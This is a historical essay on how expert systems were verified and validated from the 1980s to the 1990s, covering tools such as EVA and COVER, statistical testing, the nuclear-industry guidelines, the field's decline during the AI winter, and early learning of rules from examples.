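Lockheed wanted EVA, the Expert System Validation Associate, to check the redundancy, consistency, completeness and correctness of any expert system in any language. The developers wrote translators that turned the rules of several commercial products into logical statements, and built the checks around a theorem prover in Prolog, a programming language based on logical inference.

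To test a rule for redundancy, EVA removed it, assumed its conditions and tried to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. If the proof succeeded, the rule was redundant. For example, EVA would remove "professors are graduates", assume that someone is a professor, and prove from the other two rules that this person is a graduate.

EVA's basic conflict check detected only direct contradictions, such as "male" and "not male". For anything else, developers had to declare that two statements were incompatible. If they declared this for "male" and "pregnant", EVA tried to prove that the same person was both by reasoning backward from the two statements and assuming whatever inputs it needed. If the proof succeeded, the assumed inputs showed the developer which case would trigger the conflict. EVA needed a separate proof for each declaration, whereas KB-Reducer, which also accepted declared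 constraints, found all the conflicts in one pass. EVA could also check some weighted conclusions, and flagged a system that rated the same risk as high with 80 percent certainty and low with 90 percent.

Developers had to write these declarations, and O'Keefe and O'Leary warned that a collection of them could outgrow the rule base it was meant to check. They cite one stating that Bob and his wife cannot be at the same party. Preece and colleagues were less concerned, because developers did not need a complete list at the start. When a tool reported a conflict that depended on an impossible patient, they could see which declaration to add next.

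The papers about EVA contained only toy examples and didn't always separate finished features from planned ones, so Preece and colleagues could not tell whether its theorem proving was practical on a real rule base. Preece reports that by 1994 Lockheed was no longer developing EVA and nobody inside or outside the company was using it. One of the main reasons was that its Prolog platform was not portable, which did not count against the idea of declaring incompatibilities. It was possible that an outside company would rewrite the tools in C, but without results from a large application, the case for paying for a rewrite cannot have been strong.

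### Rules that act as steps in a procedure

All these tools treated rules as statements of fact, but many real rules are instructions. For example, a program for packing groceries might have the rule "if an item is not packed and the bag has room, then pack it". Read as logic, the rule concludes that an item is packed from the fact that it is not, but it makes sense as an instruction because applying it changes the facts. Languages such as OPS5 encouraged this style. They kept the current facts in a working memory that the rules could change, so the result could depend on the order in which the rules ran.

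For Preece, this was the main reason so many anomalies turned out to be harmless. Preece and Shinghal describe a warning from COVER about a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada. COVER reported a missing rule for the case in which a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it anyway. The system asked first whether the fuse had blown, and had no reason to go on to a replacement if the answer was no. The designer could see this at once, but COVER had no information about the order of the questions.

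Several groups therefore tried to prove properties of the program's behavior as it ran. A typical property is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment, such as that no grocery bag exceeds its weight limit. To prove this, one first shows that every bag is within its limit at the start, when the bags are empty. One then shows, for each rule, that if every bag is within its limit before the rule runs, every bag is still within its limit afterward. Then no bag can be overloaded, whatever order the engine runs the rules in.

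The methods came from conventional software. Researchers adapted SWARM, a method for programs with many simultaneous processes. The research institute SRI used its theorem provers, and Honeywell drew on Edsger Dijkstra's techniques for proving programs correct. Researchers applied these methods to toy problems such as tic-tac-toe and bagging groceries, which took a great deal of effort even with software support. Preece knew of only one industrial-scale success, at IBM, which had adapted its "cleanroom" method of software development. He still thought the approach promising, partly because it could cover a system that mixed rules with ordinary code.

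The other obstacle was the lack of formal specifications. A rule checker can look for contradictions without one, but a proof about a particular program needs a formal statement of what that program must do. Experience had shown that such statements were hard to get because the tasks were so ill-defined. Without them, verification could establish little more than consistency. Meseguer and Preece, in *Assessing the Role of Formal Specifications in Verification and Validation*, compared this to checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large for the machine to store. That check is useful, but a program can pass it and still get every answer wrong.

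## Requirements, performance tests and official guidelines, 1987 to 1999

In 1988, Rushby proposed that developers who could not write a complete specification start with a partial one. Without any requirements, a tester cannot recognize a failure, because almost any advice can look reasonable when the system gives it. The mistake may be discovered only during an autopsy or when a mechanic takes the engine apart.

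### What the system must do and must never do

Rushby first separated service requirements from competency requirements. Service requirements include input and output formats, the program's speed and the explanations it offers. A developer can state and test these as exactly as for any other software. Competency requirements concern the system's knowledge, and some may have to stay vague. For example, a factory may want a program that diagnoses machine faults as well as its own experts do.

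Rushby then divided competency requirements into desired ones, which describe how well the system should perform, and minimum ones, which limit how badly it may perform. Preece gives the example of a program that plans how to load vehicles. At a minimum, the program must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the vehicle's operators. The desired requirement is that at least 90 percent of its loads should be within 15 percent of the best possible arrangement. This is hard to test, because it may be difficult to say what the best arrangement is.

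Rushby's example was AALPS, a system that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Crews might drop some of the equipment by parachute, and the aircraft had to stay balanced while they moved heavy items inside it. It was hard to tell whether a loading plan was the best one, but an ordinary program could check a finished plan by calculating the aircraft's center of gravity at every stage of unloading, and reject it if the balance ever went outside its limits.

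This kind of check doesn't use the rules, so it would work just as well on a plan from a learned model. Rushby thought that precise minimum requirements might decide whether people accepted AI software for critical work. But they are easier to write for some tasks than others. A hospital can forbid its system to recommend a drug the patient is allergic to, and a short program can enforce that, but no short program can detect when the system has identified the wrong bacterium.

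### What "90 percent correct" means

To test a desired requirement, developers need to decide how well the system must perform. O'Keefe and O'Leary use the term "acceptable performance range" for the performance that users and sponsors will accept. It might be the level of an expert, a good trainee or, where people do the job inconsistently, something better than the current experts. O'Keefe and O'Leary doubt that an expert's signature on the finished system shows it is valid, though it may help with legal liability. They also reject professional exams as tests, because the exams cover broad knowledge at a minimum level and most expert systems are narrow.

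Developers typically ran test cases, counted how often the system agreed with an expert, and reported that it was, say, 90 percent correct. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that such a figure may be meaningless, because it depends on the cases used. Much of an expert's work is routine, and people need the expert mainly for the difficult cases.

They give the example of a system that predicts which companies will go bankrupt. About 95 to 98 percent of American firms do not go bankrupt in any one year. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 firms in a test set go bankrupt. A program that always predicts survival will be right 97 percent of the time. The table compares this program with an invented system that finds 20 of the 30 bankruptcies but raises 40 false alarms.

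| | Always predicts survival | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcies found, out of 30 | 0 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 970 sound firms | 0 | 40 |
| Correct overall | 97% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.42 |

The second system is the only one of any use to a bank, and it has the lower score. Kappa, a statistic for measuring how far two raters agree, puts them in the right order because it allows for agreement by chance:

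kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Someone who always says "survives" will agree with the outcome 97 percent of the time, but chance would produce the same agreement, so kappa is zero. In O'Keefe and O'Leary's worked example, a system and an expert sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 65 percent of them. Chance would produce about 49 percent agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.32, not significantly different from zero with only 20 cases.

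Another remedy is to change the mix of cases, since O'Keefe and O'Leary caution that survivors will dominate a test set drawn in natural proportions. If the set has 30 firms of each kind, the first program scores 50 percent and the second about 81 percent. But this mix understates how often alarms are false. Only about 6 percent of the second program's alarms are false in the balanced set, compared with two-thirds in the original 1,000 firms. A tester who wants to know both the balanced score and how often alarms are false in natural proportions has to use both mixes.

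The outcomes can also mislead. If a bank withdraws its support from a company because its expert predicts failure, the prediction may cause the company to fail.

The performance required of a system depends on who suffers from its mistakes. O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish the builder's risk, that testers will reject a valid system, from the user's risk, that they will accept an invalid one. A high user's risk was tolerable for R1 because people had configured computers rather poorly before it. For a medical system, the user's risk has to be close to zero. The same reasoning applies to individual answers. It may be acceptable for a system to mistake category A for B but never for C, which is a minimum requirement expressed statistically.

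In 1987 O'Keefe, Osman Balci and Eric Smith proposed treating validation as a hypothesis test. The tester starts from the assumption that the system is valid, for a stated performance range and a stated kind of input, and looks for evidence against it. If the system and an expert each give a number for every case, the tester subtracts one from the other and calculates a confidence interval for the average difference:

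average difference ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, *n* is the number of cases, and *t* comes from a standard table. If the interval includes zero, the difference between system and expert is not statistically significant.

Suppose the system's ratings average one point too high, with a standard deviation of two points. With ten cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, and the system passes. With forty cases and the same results, it runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, and the system fails. A developer could therefore get a system to pass by testing it on fewer cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary urge caution with small samples and report an objection by Hilden and Habbema, who wanted developers to be required to prove that a system was good. The objection seems right, particularly for a field that often had ten or fifteen test cases.

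Rushby suggested comparing expert systems with a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few facts about each case. Psychologists had found that such formulas often predicted outcomes better than experienced judges did, a result that AI researchers hardly knew. In one study of students' grades at the University of Oregon, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual grades. Adding up the same facts with equal weights gave 0.60, and weights fitted to the outcomes gave 0.69. Rushby saw little point in building a complex system that could not clearly beat such a formula. The formula could also save experts' time, because a tester could run many cases through both it and the expert system and send the experts mainly those on which the two disagreed. This would miss cases where both made the same mistake.

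### Choosing the test cases

According to Rushby, the plan for R1's acceptance test was to have 12 experts examine 50 computer orders, have the developers fix the problems, and repeat this with new orders until the results were good enough. In practice, each round used only the ten most recent orders, and R1 went into service after five rounds. A year later, a human expert was still changing 40 to 50 percent of its configurations. Many of the test orders had been trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones. John McDermott, who developed R1, admitted that it had been "still a very inexperienced configurer" when the testing ended.

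Preece describes two systematic ways to choose test cases. Function-based testing starts from what the system is supposed to do, and structure-based testing starts from how the developers built it.

A common function-based technique is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and to test one or two members of each. If a cancer protocol prescribes the same dose for every blood count below a threshold, one patient below it can stand for the others. Testers usually add a patient exactly at the threshold, where mistakes are likely. The technique greatly reduces the number of test cases, but it assumes that the program treats the whole class alike, so it could miss a stray rule about one particular blood count.

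For structure-based testing, Rushby adapted the standards that software engineers used for ordinary code. The minimum standard is that every rule should apply in some test. A stricter one is that every rule should also fail to apply in another test. Both are easy to measure but can miss serious faults. In the dose table from the ONCOCIN example, the four patients in rows 1, 3, 5 and 6 satisfy both standards, since each triggers a different rule. Testing them reveals neither the conflict in row 2 nor the missing rule in row 8. Counting rules gives a tester no reason to try the row 8 patient, but a written protocol that covered that patient would.

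Rushby considered tests of rule combinations a matter for research. Even a test of row 2 might reveal nothing, because an engine that stops at the first successful rule reports only one dose. Rushby therefore wanted engines to have a testing mode that followed every successful path, so that the tester would see both doses.

When developers had few test cases, they could derive new ones from them. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest taking a case with an accepted answer and changing one input at a time. For example, if a figure should have no effect on a financial recommendation, the tester can set it to its extreme values and see whether the recommendation changes. In engineering, a simulation could supply new cases. In Rushby's example, the tester introduces a fault into a mathematical model of an electrical circuit, gives the resulting symptoms to the expert system, and checks whether it identifies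 the fault. This method can produce any number of cases with known answers, as long as the model is accurate.

### Instructions from government and industry

By the late 1980s, developers had many techniques but little guidance on which to use. Rushby quotes two engineers, Green and Keyes, who described the resulting vicious circle, in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody did it because nobody required it. Several organizations responsible for safety tried to break the circle by writing instructions.

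NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had a method for developing expert systems through a series of prototypes, each aimed at the largest remaining risk. Written requirements were recommended but optional. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, argued that verification and validation were impossible without requirements, and proposed changes to the method. Requirements would become compulsory for highly critical projects, but only after the early prototypes had settled the main uncertainties. Developers would also have to write a formal test plan, and would get a checklist of special tests to choose from. Gilstrap did not prescribe particular tests, because nobody yet had enough experience to set standards and premature ones might hold the technology back.

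The largest effort came from the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute jointly paid Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to work out how to check expert systems for nuclear power plants. The Commission published the results in 1995 as the eight-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software and conventional software*. SAIC identified 153 techniques for checking conventional software and assessed which of 52 types of defect each could detect. It concluded that these techniques worked well for every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which needed its own methods.

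SAIC turned this catalog into instructions by asking the developer three questions:

1. Is the project at the stage of requirements, design or implementation?
2. Is the part under test the knowledge base, a reusable component such as the inference engine, or conventional software?
3. How strict do the checks need to be, on a three-level scale based on the system's complexity and the integrity it requires?

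The answers give 27 combinations. Miller (1993), in *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of AI Systems*, describes an interim version with 28 plans, one for each combination and one for maintenance, which drew on 31 recommended techniques. EPRI's edition of the final *Guidelines* reduced these plans to 16 packages, with detailed procedures for 11 techniques. Each package listed its techniques in order of use. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it also specified the qualifications testers needed, what they should measure, and when they should accept, conditionally accept or reject the system. This was a considerable advance on usual practice, which SAIC had found to be mostly unsystematic testing of finished systems.

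Validation scenarios followed these checks. They were realistic runs of the whole system in situations known to cause trouble. Mirsky, Hayes and Miller, who wrote the volume of the *Guidelines* on this subject, examined 39 validations of nuclear software and found no rules for how many scenarios to run or of what type. They ranked the types by importance, with plant scenarios first and test scenarios second, and tested their selection procedure on two expert systems, one that helped reactor operators choose emergency procedures and one that advised the Commission's staff during an emergency. The selection procedure worked, but an experienced nuclear engineer still had to make the final choice of scenarios.

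SAIC's project summary extends the guidelines to neural networks on the grounds that AI systems consist largely of conventional code. That argument is weak for the network itself, because its answers depend on fitted numbers much as an expert system's answers depend on its knowledge base, the one part that conventional techniques could not handle. There is a better case for applying the scenarios to neural networks, since the scenarios test what a system does, however its developers built it, as Mirsky and colleagues point out.

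The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995) was a draft handbook for highway engineers, which the agency circulated for comment and planned to test in several states. It describes many existing procedures as so poorly documented that only their inventors could use them. Under its approach, a developer writes specifications and has an expert certify them, then divides the rule base into smaller parts and proves that each is complete and consistent. Other chapters cover true-or-false tests for checking the underlying knowledge with experts, and the number of cases needed to estimate a success rate. The team tried the procedures on PAMEX, a 327-rule system for managing road maintenance, using pen and paper and some computer help with the mathematics. They found programming errors that neither its developers nor its users had known about.

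The handbook accepted that the specifications would stay partly vague, and said that a conventional program might be the better choice if developers could specify a task precisely enough. Rushby's minimum requirements largely avoid this difficulty.

The European Safe-KBS project, which finished in 1998, studied expert systems in safety-critical work. *The 5th European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems* (Coenen, 1999) reports a discussion of where such work might lead. Anca Vermesan of Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian organization that certifies ships, described certification as the most advanced use of the field's techniques. Jeffrey Voas, an American specialist in software testing, distrusted certificates that rested on developers' promises and auditors' spot checks, because "dirty water can run from clean pipes". Voas wanted groups of users to test the finished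 product. Two other researchers objected that this would show only that the software was robust, not that its knowledge was correct, and Voas agreed. Vermesan said that shipowners had created the demand for certification in shipping, and doubted that the owners of software, including expert systems, wanted it as much.

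## How the research community shrank and dispersed

The Oslo symposium of 1999, which thirty people from ten countries attended, was probably the last of its series. Voas and Vermesan disagreed there about certificates. Coenen, who chaired the symposium with Vermesan, called it very successful.

### The meetings, 1988 to 1999

The field's regular meetings began in 1988 with a workshop at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). O'Leary (1994), in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems*, counted about 125 papers from the first five yearly workshops. From 1989, every International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence also included a workshop, and the European AI conference hosted others. EUROVAV, the European symposium, started in Cambridge in 1991. NASA, the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, and the European Community's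 ESPRIT program all funded large projects. O'Leary attributes the activity partly to the many expert systems built since the mid-1980s, all of which needed testing, and partly to their growing use in aerospace and medicine.

Outsiders would have had trouble obtaining most of this work, because few copies of the workshop proceedings reached anyone who had not attended. O'Leary published 11 of the papers, less than a tenth of the total, in a journal in 1994. Other editors had produced collections, one of which reprinted more than 50 articles, so anyone who knew to look for the main results could find them in a good library.

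The researchers were still finding improvements to make. One of the 11 papers in O'Leary's collection presented a tool, DIVER, that found the anomalies in one system in 10 minutes. Another tool, COVER, had needed three and a half hours. O'Leary hoped that another collection would appear in five years, covering the workshops from 1993 to 1998.

At the close of the Oslo symposium, Coenen reported a general consensus that the 2001 symposium should be in Germany, and said the one in 2003 would be in Poland. The computer science bibliography dblp lists proceedings of the European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems (EUROVAV) for 1991, 1993, 1995, 1997, 1998 and 1999, and nothing later. EUROVAV had published proceedings every time until then, so most likely neither of the planned symposia took place, although a small meeting can be held without publishing anything.

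The participants in Oslo also debated what their subject should be. Coenen proposed widening it to cover all AI systems and named two candidates, intelligent agents and case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. Most delegates agreed. Rik Gerrits, from a Dutch company that made a rule-checking tool, wanted to narrow the scope to "true" knowledge-based systems.

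Neither of Coenen's candidates was a neural network, although banks were already using them. The historian Thomas Haigh's column *Between the Booms* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024) describes a digit-recognition network from Bell Labs that went into commercial check-reading machines in 1996. The Oslo program had already widened to include talks on databases, business processes and knowledge management. With only 30 people, very few were working on any one of these topics.

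Interest in expert systems themselves had also passed its peak. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, counted the books in the library of a university with a strong AI group. The number with "expert systems" in the title grew fastest between 1986 and 1992, and few new ones appeared after that, while the number with "artificial intelligence" in the title was still growing in 1999. One library's catalog is a rough measure, but if it reflects the wider trend, people were already writing less about expert systems when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its guidelines in 1995.

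Batarseh and Gonzalez reassessed the field in *Validation of knowledge-based systems* (online in 2013, in print in 2015) and found that its importance had been declining for a decade, that research had "reduced drastically", and that industry still lacked rigorous validation methods. They list continued software failures among the main reasons for the decline, which is odd, since failures are normally a reason to do more checking. The end of EUROVAV suggests that the decline began somewhat earlier than they say.

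### Where the researchers went

Of nine researchers who knew these methods, most stayed in research and worked on subjects not far from machine learning. We would expect the opposite if machine learning had missed the methods because the community dispersed.

| Researcher | Work on checking expert systems | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Alun Preece | COVER and the definitions of the four anomalies | The Semantic Web (web data that programs can reason with), then explainable AI |
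| Frans Coenen | Co-chair of EUROVAV in 1999 | Data mining |
| Jan Vanthienen | Decision tables; co-editor of the 1997 proceedings | Models of business decisions; rules extracted from neural networks |
| Frank van Harmelen | Co-editor of the 1997 proceedings and editor of the 1998 ones | The Semantic Web, including its ontology language, OWL |
| Luc De Raedt | Machine learning as an aid to validation | Learning logical rules from data; combining logic with probability |
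| Nirmalie Wiratunga | Automatic correction of faulty rules | Case-based reasoning; explaining learned models |
| Tim Menzies | Testing and maintaining knowledge bases | Predicting from data where software has bugs |
| John Rushby | The 1988 report for NASA | Formal verification; safety arguments for aircraft and autonomous systems |
| Avelino Gonzalez | Validation with test cases | Programs that learn behavior by observing people |

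Most of the nine later worked on or with learned models, so the field of machine learning included people who knew how to check a rule base, though they may not have used that knowledge.

Vanthienen is the clearest example of someone who did. In Oslo he showed how to reorganize an expert system on Spanish social security law into a hierarchy of decision tables that a program called PROLOGA could check. Four years later, Baesens, Setiono, Mues and Vanthienen published *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003). They trained neural networks on three sets of loan data, extracted if-then rules that approximated the networks' decisions, and arranged the rules in decision tables for credit managers to consult. Gaps and contradictions are easy to see in such a table, as they were in ONCOCIN's. But because the rules are only approximate, the network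 may still treat some applicants differently from what the table shows.

Wiratunga's work in Oslo was already close to machine learning. With Robin Boswell and others at Robert Gordon University in Scotland, Wiratunga was developing KRUSTWorks, a set of tools that revised a rule base when it gave wrong answers on a set of training cases. The tools could change existing rules but not write new ones, so they needed a rule base to start from and could not have worked on a neural network.

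In 1991 De Raedt, Sablon and Bruynooghe proposed checking a knowledge base with a program that learned concepts by asking the user about examples. De Raedt, whose background was in machine learning, later worked mainly on learning rules and reasoning with them, and much less on checking them.

Coenen adopted the standards of the new field. In Oslo, Coenen had suggested checking databases with the methods used for knowledge bases. Soon afterward, at Liverpool, Coenen was writing data-mining programs and publishing standard data sets that other researchers could use to benchmark their own.

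Others used the field's vocabulary and literature in their later work. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), Preece and several colleagues used the distinction between verification and validation to separate what developers, theorists, ethicists and users want from an explanation of a learned model. Menzies and Charles Pecheur published a survey of verification, validation and AI in 2005. Gonzalez supervised the doctorate of Batarseh, who later led the 2021 survey of AI assurance, at the University of Central Florida. Of the nine, Gonzalez is the only clear example of a teacher whose student took the subject into machine learning.

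Established researchers were therefore available, and the field probably suffered more from the loss of new ones. Haigh found no evidence that AI professors left for other areas in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, which reduced the opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. The field's European meeting drew about 30 people, so a few unfunded doctorates could leave nobody to organize the next one.

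Something similar happened in industry. In the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), a recorded discussion among people who had built the industry, the historian Hansen Hsu repeated Peter Hart's account of Syntelligence, an expert-systems company Hart co-founded. When its owners sold it, its experience did not return to the universities or reach new graduate students, so that "a lot of this knowledge is having to be reinvented". Hsu was reporting a conversation that was more about building expert systems than checking them, but the same would have happened to any testing methods a company had developed itself.

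### What happened in the AI winter

The money and attention that expert systems lost had arrived only a few years before. More than 7,500 people attended the 1985 international AI conference in Los Angeles, where, according to Gaines, thousands tried to get into lecture halls that held at most 500. A 1985 forecast put the AI market at more than $4 billion by 1990. DARPA had started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

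Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) describes how the boom ended. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing. Companies that had bought expert-system software struggled to develop the skills to use it and had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999, the year of the Oslo symposium.

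The pioneers who met in 2018 disagreed about why expert systems had declined, but none of them blamed a lack of testing. Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project to encode common sense, blamed the tools, which were so complicated that customers switched off their best features. Edward Feigenbaum quoted the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, who had told him it was "too hard to get the knowledge".

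The companies also disappeared at different times. Haigh, who also attended, had expected to hear about firms with no real business, and was surprised that most had found customers and grown to annual revenues of $10 million to $30 million. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, traced four of the best-known firms. Other companies bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999. Teknowledge, which still had about 50 employees and annual revenue of $12 million in 2000, ceased to operate between 2007 and 2010. IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

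Government funding shrank but did not end. Brian McCune, whose company worked for the military, recalled a 1989 discussion about whether to end the Defense Department's AI funding. Someone said that one logistics program had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. McCune was speaking almost 30 years later and had benefited from that money, so the figure may be exaggerated.

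Work on verification and validation held up even better, and the field had its best decade during the AI winter. The AAAI workshops started in 1988, after DARPA had begun to withdraw, and EUROVAV started three years later. The American nuclear and highway agencies published their guidance in 1995, and the European Safe-KBS project ran until 1998. Agencies responsible for reactor safety were evidently willing to pay for research on expert systems years after investors had lost interest.

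Historians disagree about when that winter was. In the conventional account, given by Senator, the first winter ran from the mid-1970s to 1980, following a critical British report by James Lighthill, and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Haigh argued in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that the AI community grew steadily throughout the 1970s. Haigh's lecture slides show that membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Haigh also describes the later winter as much longer, a two-decade slump that ended only with the revival of neural networks in the 2010s.

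If the AI winter ended in the mid-1990s, most of machine learning's growth came afterward, and a stigma would have had to persist through that growth to discourage researchers from borrowing from expert systems. If the winter lasted until about 2010, it covered the whole period in which they might have done so.

Even the longer winter may have been local. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, complains that most histories of AI are by insiders with a narrowly American perspective. The historian David Brock (2018), in *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings*, focuses mainly on what came before the slump, and argues that AI researchers can now learn much from how the expert-system community worked to make its programs intelligible.

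### Who avoided the words

At the AAAI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale imagined a collapse in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". His warning is not evidence that anyone later did so. Haigh reports that some corporate AI groups did continue under other names, and that the idea of automating a process with rules returned in the 1990s as "business logic". Senator writes that during AI winters, research proposals avoid the term AI in favor of terms such as "decision support" or "optimization", but cites no particular proposals. Companies had often promoted the name "expert system" itself in the 1980s because it was less controversial than "artificial intelligence".

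Some members of the verification community felt the distrust themselves. In Oslo, Antoni Ligeza of Cracow wanted to base rule checking on database theory, partly because "people trust DB technology, they do not trust expert systems".

Senator's counts of paper titles allow a rough test. AAAI's conference on innovative applications accepted only papers on systems already in use. The word "expert" appeared in the titles of 21 of its 73 papers (29 percent) from 1989 to 1991, and 16 of 86 (19 percent) from 1992 to 1996. The decline was erratic, with eight such papers in 1991, one in 1992 and five in 1993. It could also mean simply that people were building fewer expert systems.

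Some users kept the name "expert system". Gaines quotes an article from 2000 in which engineers at the drug company Eli Lilly described an expert system that monitored fermentation tanks. They had validated it by comparing its conclusions with those of the plant's specialist, Phil, who was satisfied within a few weeks. The system saved him 40 hours a month, and colleagues called it "Phil in a box". Phil and many of the plant's other experienced staff took early retirement in 1993, which must have made it harder to repeat the comparison.

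### Whether the stigma kept the methods out

If the label was the obstacle, methods without it should have reached machine learning sooner. The dates give this only limited support.

The best evidence that the stigma of the AI label mattered is the history of a method for testing a program when nobody knows the right answer. In 1993, O'Keefe and O'Leary suggested changing one input of an accepted case and checking whether the expert system's answer changed as it should. In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a more general version for ordinary software, called metamorphic testing. By 2008, Christian Murphy and colleagues at Columbia University were applying metamorphic testing to machine learning programs. The version that reached machine learning was the one without the AI label, but it was also more general and better developed, which may be enough to explain its adoption.

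Software engineers had long measured coverage, or how much of a program their tests exercised, and Rushby adapted the idea to rules in 1988. Coverage carried no stigma, and programmers used it throughout the AI winter. Yet only in 2017 did Pei and colleagues publish DeepXplore, a tool that measures how many of a neural network's units a set of tests activates. Low demand is a more likely reason for the delay than stigma, because neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s and few people needed to test large ones before then.

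Other ideas also spread despite their AI label. In 1988, as the boom was ending, Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which represent how strongly one belief should affect another and update those beliefs as evidence arrives. Pearl, an AI researcher, presented them as a new way to represent knowledge. According to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Haigh quotes, leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years. Bayesian networks could be fitted to data and solved problems these researchers already had, whereas a rule checker was of no use to someone whose system had no rules.

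Stigma probably did harm indirectly, by making grants scarcer and keeping researchers apart. Haigh writes that neural-network researchers preferred to call their work machine learning, partly because the AI winter had tainted the name AI. They also felt out of place at AAAI, where symbolic methods dominated. In 2011, Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee, but few were interested.

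But this separation began before the AI winter. AI textbooks had dropped neural networks by the 1980s, and much of the research on them went on in engineering and psychology departments. Neural-network researchers had their own conference from 1987, a year before the first AAAI workshop on verification and validation. Few of them would have been at the workshop, where the organizers handed out the proceedings.

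## How machine learning came to test programs by benchmark

Machine learning researchers had held their own workshops since 1981, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Some of them, like the people who built expert systems, needed experts' knowledge, which was slow to collect by interview.

### Learning rules from examples

In 1977, Feigenbaum had called this the bottleneck problem of applied AI. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, thought slowness was only part of the problem. Tests at his laboratory in Edinburgh had shown that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. But experts train apprentices mostly with well-chosen examples. Michie therefore proposed giving the examples to a program and letting it work out the rules. The expert would read the rules, check them mentally,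 and supply more examples wherever a rule looked wrong.

Michie's leading example came from the University of Illinois. *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999, a reissue of their 1980 paper) compared two ways of getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. The researchers wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' accounts of how they made a diagnosis, and got the other from a program that searched diagnosed plants for combinations of symptoms that fitted the plants with one disease and no others. The experiment covered 15 diseases and recorded 35 facts about each plant, with 290 cases for training and 340 for testing.

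For each disease, the rules gave a degree of match between 0 and 1. The system named the best match first and listed any other disease within 0.2 of it as an alternative. In 1983, Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, gave these results for 340 cases:

| | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease named first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
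| Right disease named first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Alternative diagnoses per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Minimum match required | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The learned rules ranked the right disease first much more often than the experts' rules did. But the experts' rules almost always had it on the list, so the difference would matter less to a grower who could show a short list to a specialist. The comparison was also slightly flawed, because the team chose the minimum match and the formulas for combining evidence by experiment, separately for each set of rules. If they used the 340 test cases to make these choices, the cases were no longer fully held out.

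Michie reports different figures from a 1976 version with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. In that version, the experts' rules scored 83 percent and the learned rules more than 99 percent. Barry Jacobsen, the plant pathologist whose knowledge went into the experts' rules, then improved them to 93 percent, and finally adopted the learned rules as his own reference material. The learned rules scored higher in every comparison, by about 3 to 26 points depending on the version and the measure. This is reasonable support for Michie's view that experts know more than they can say.

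A person could still read the learned rules. One rule diagnosed purple seed stain under either of two conditions, the second of which was that the plant had normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. That condition did not mention the seeds' color, but it was enough to tell the disease from the others in the data. A pathologist reading the rule might well ask how it would classify a disease that was not in the data, which no test on those 340 cases could show.

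The test cases also had faults, at least in the copy that other researchers used. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, obtained that copy from a public archive and found impossible combinations of values in it. Bloedorn forwarded Edwards's notes to the archive in *Soybean data explanation* (1992). In 144 of the 340 test cases, the plant had a normal stem but had also lodged, or fallen over, which counts as a stem abnormality. In 39 cases, the data gave a color for a stem canker that was recorded as absent. Edwards concluded that someone had probably reversed the codes for yes and no in the lodging column.

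Edwards corrected the data and ran a set of diagnostic rules on it again. The average share of cases the rules identified rose from 82.9 percent to 83.0, although false diagnoses of brown stem rot fell by 73. An error in more than two-fifths of the test cases had barely changed the figure that most people would have reported. A check against declared constraints, like those EVA and KB-Reducer offered, would have found the error immediately. Michalski and colleagues had built such a check into their advisory program, which signaled an error if a user's answers formed an impossible combination.

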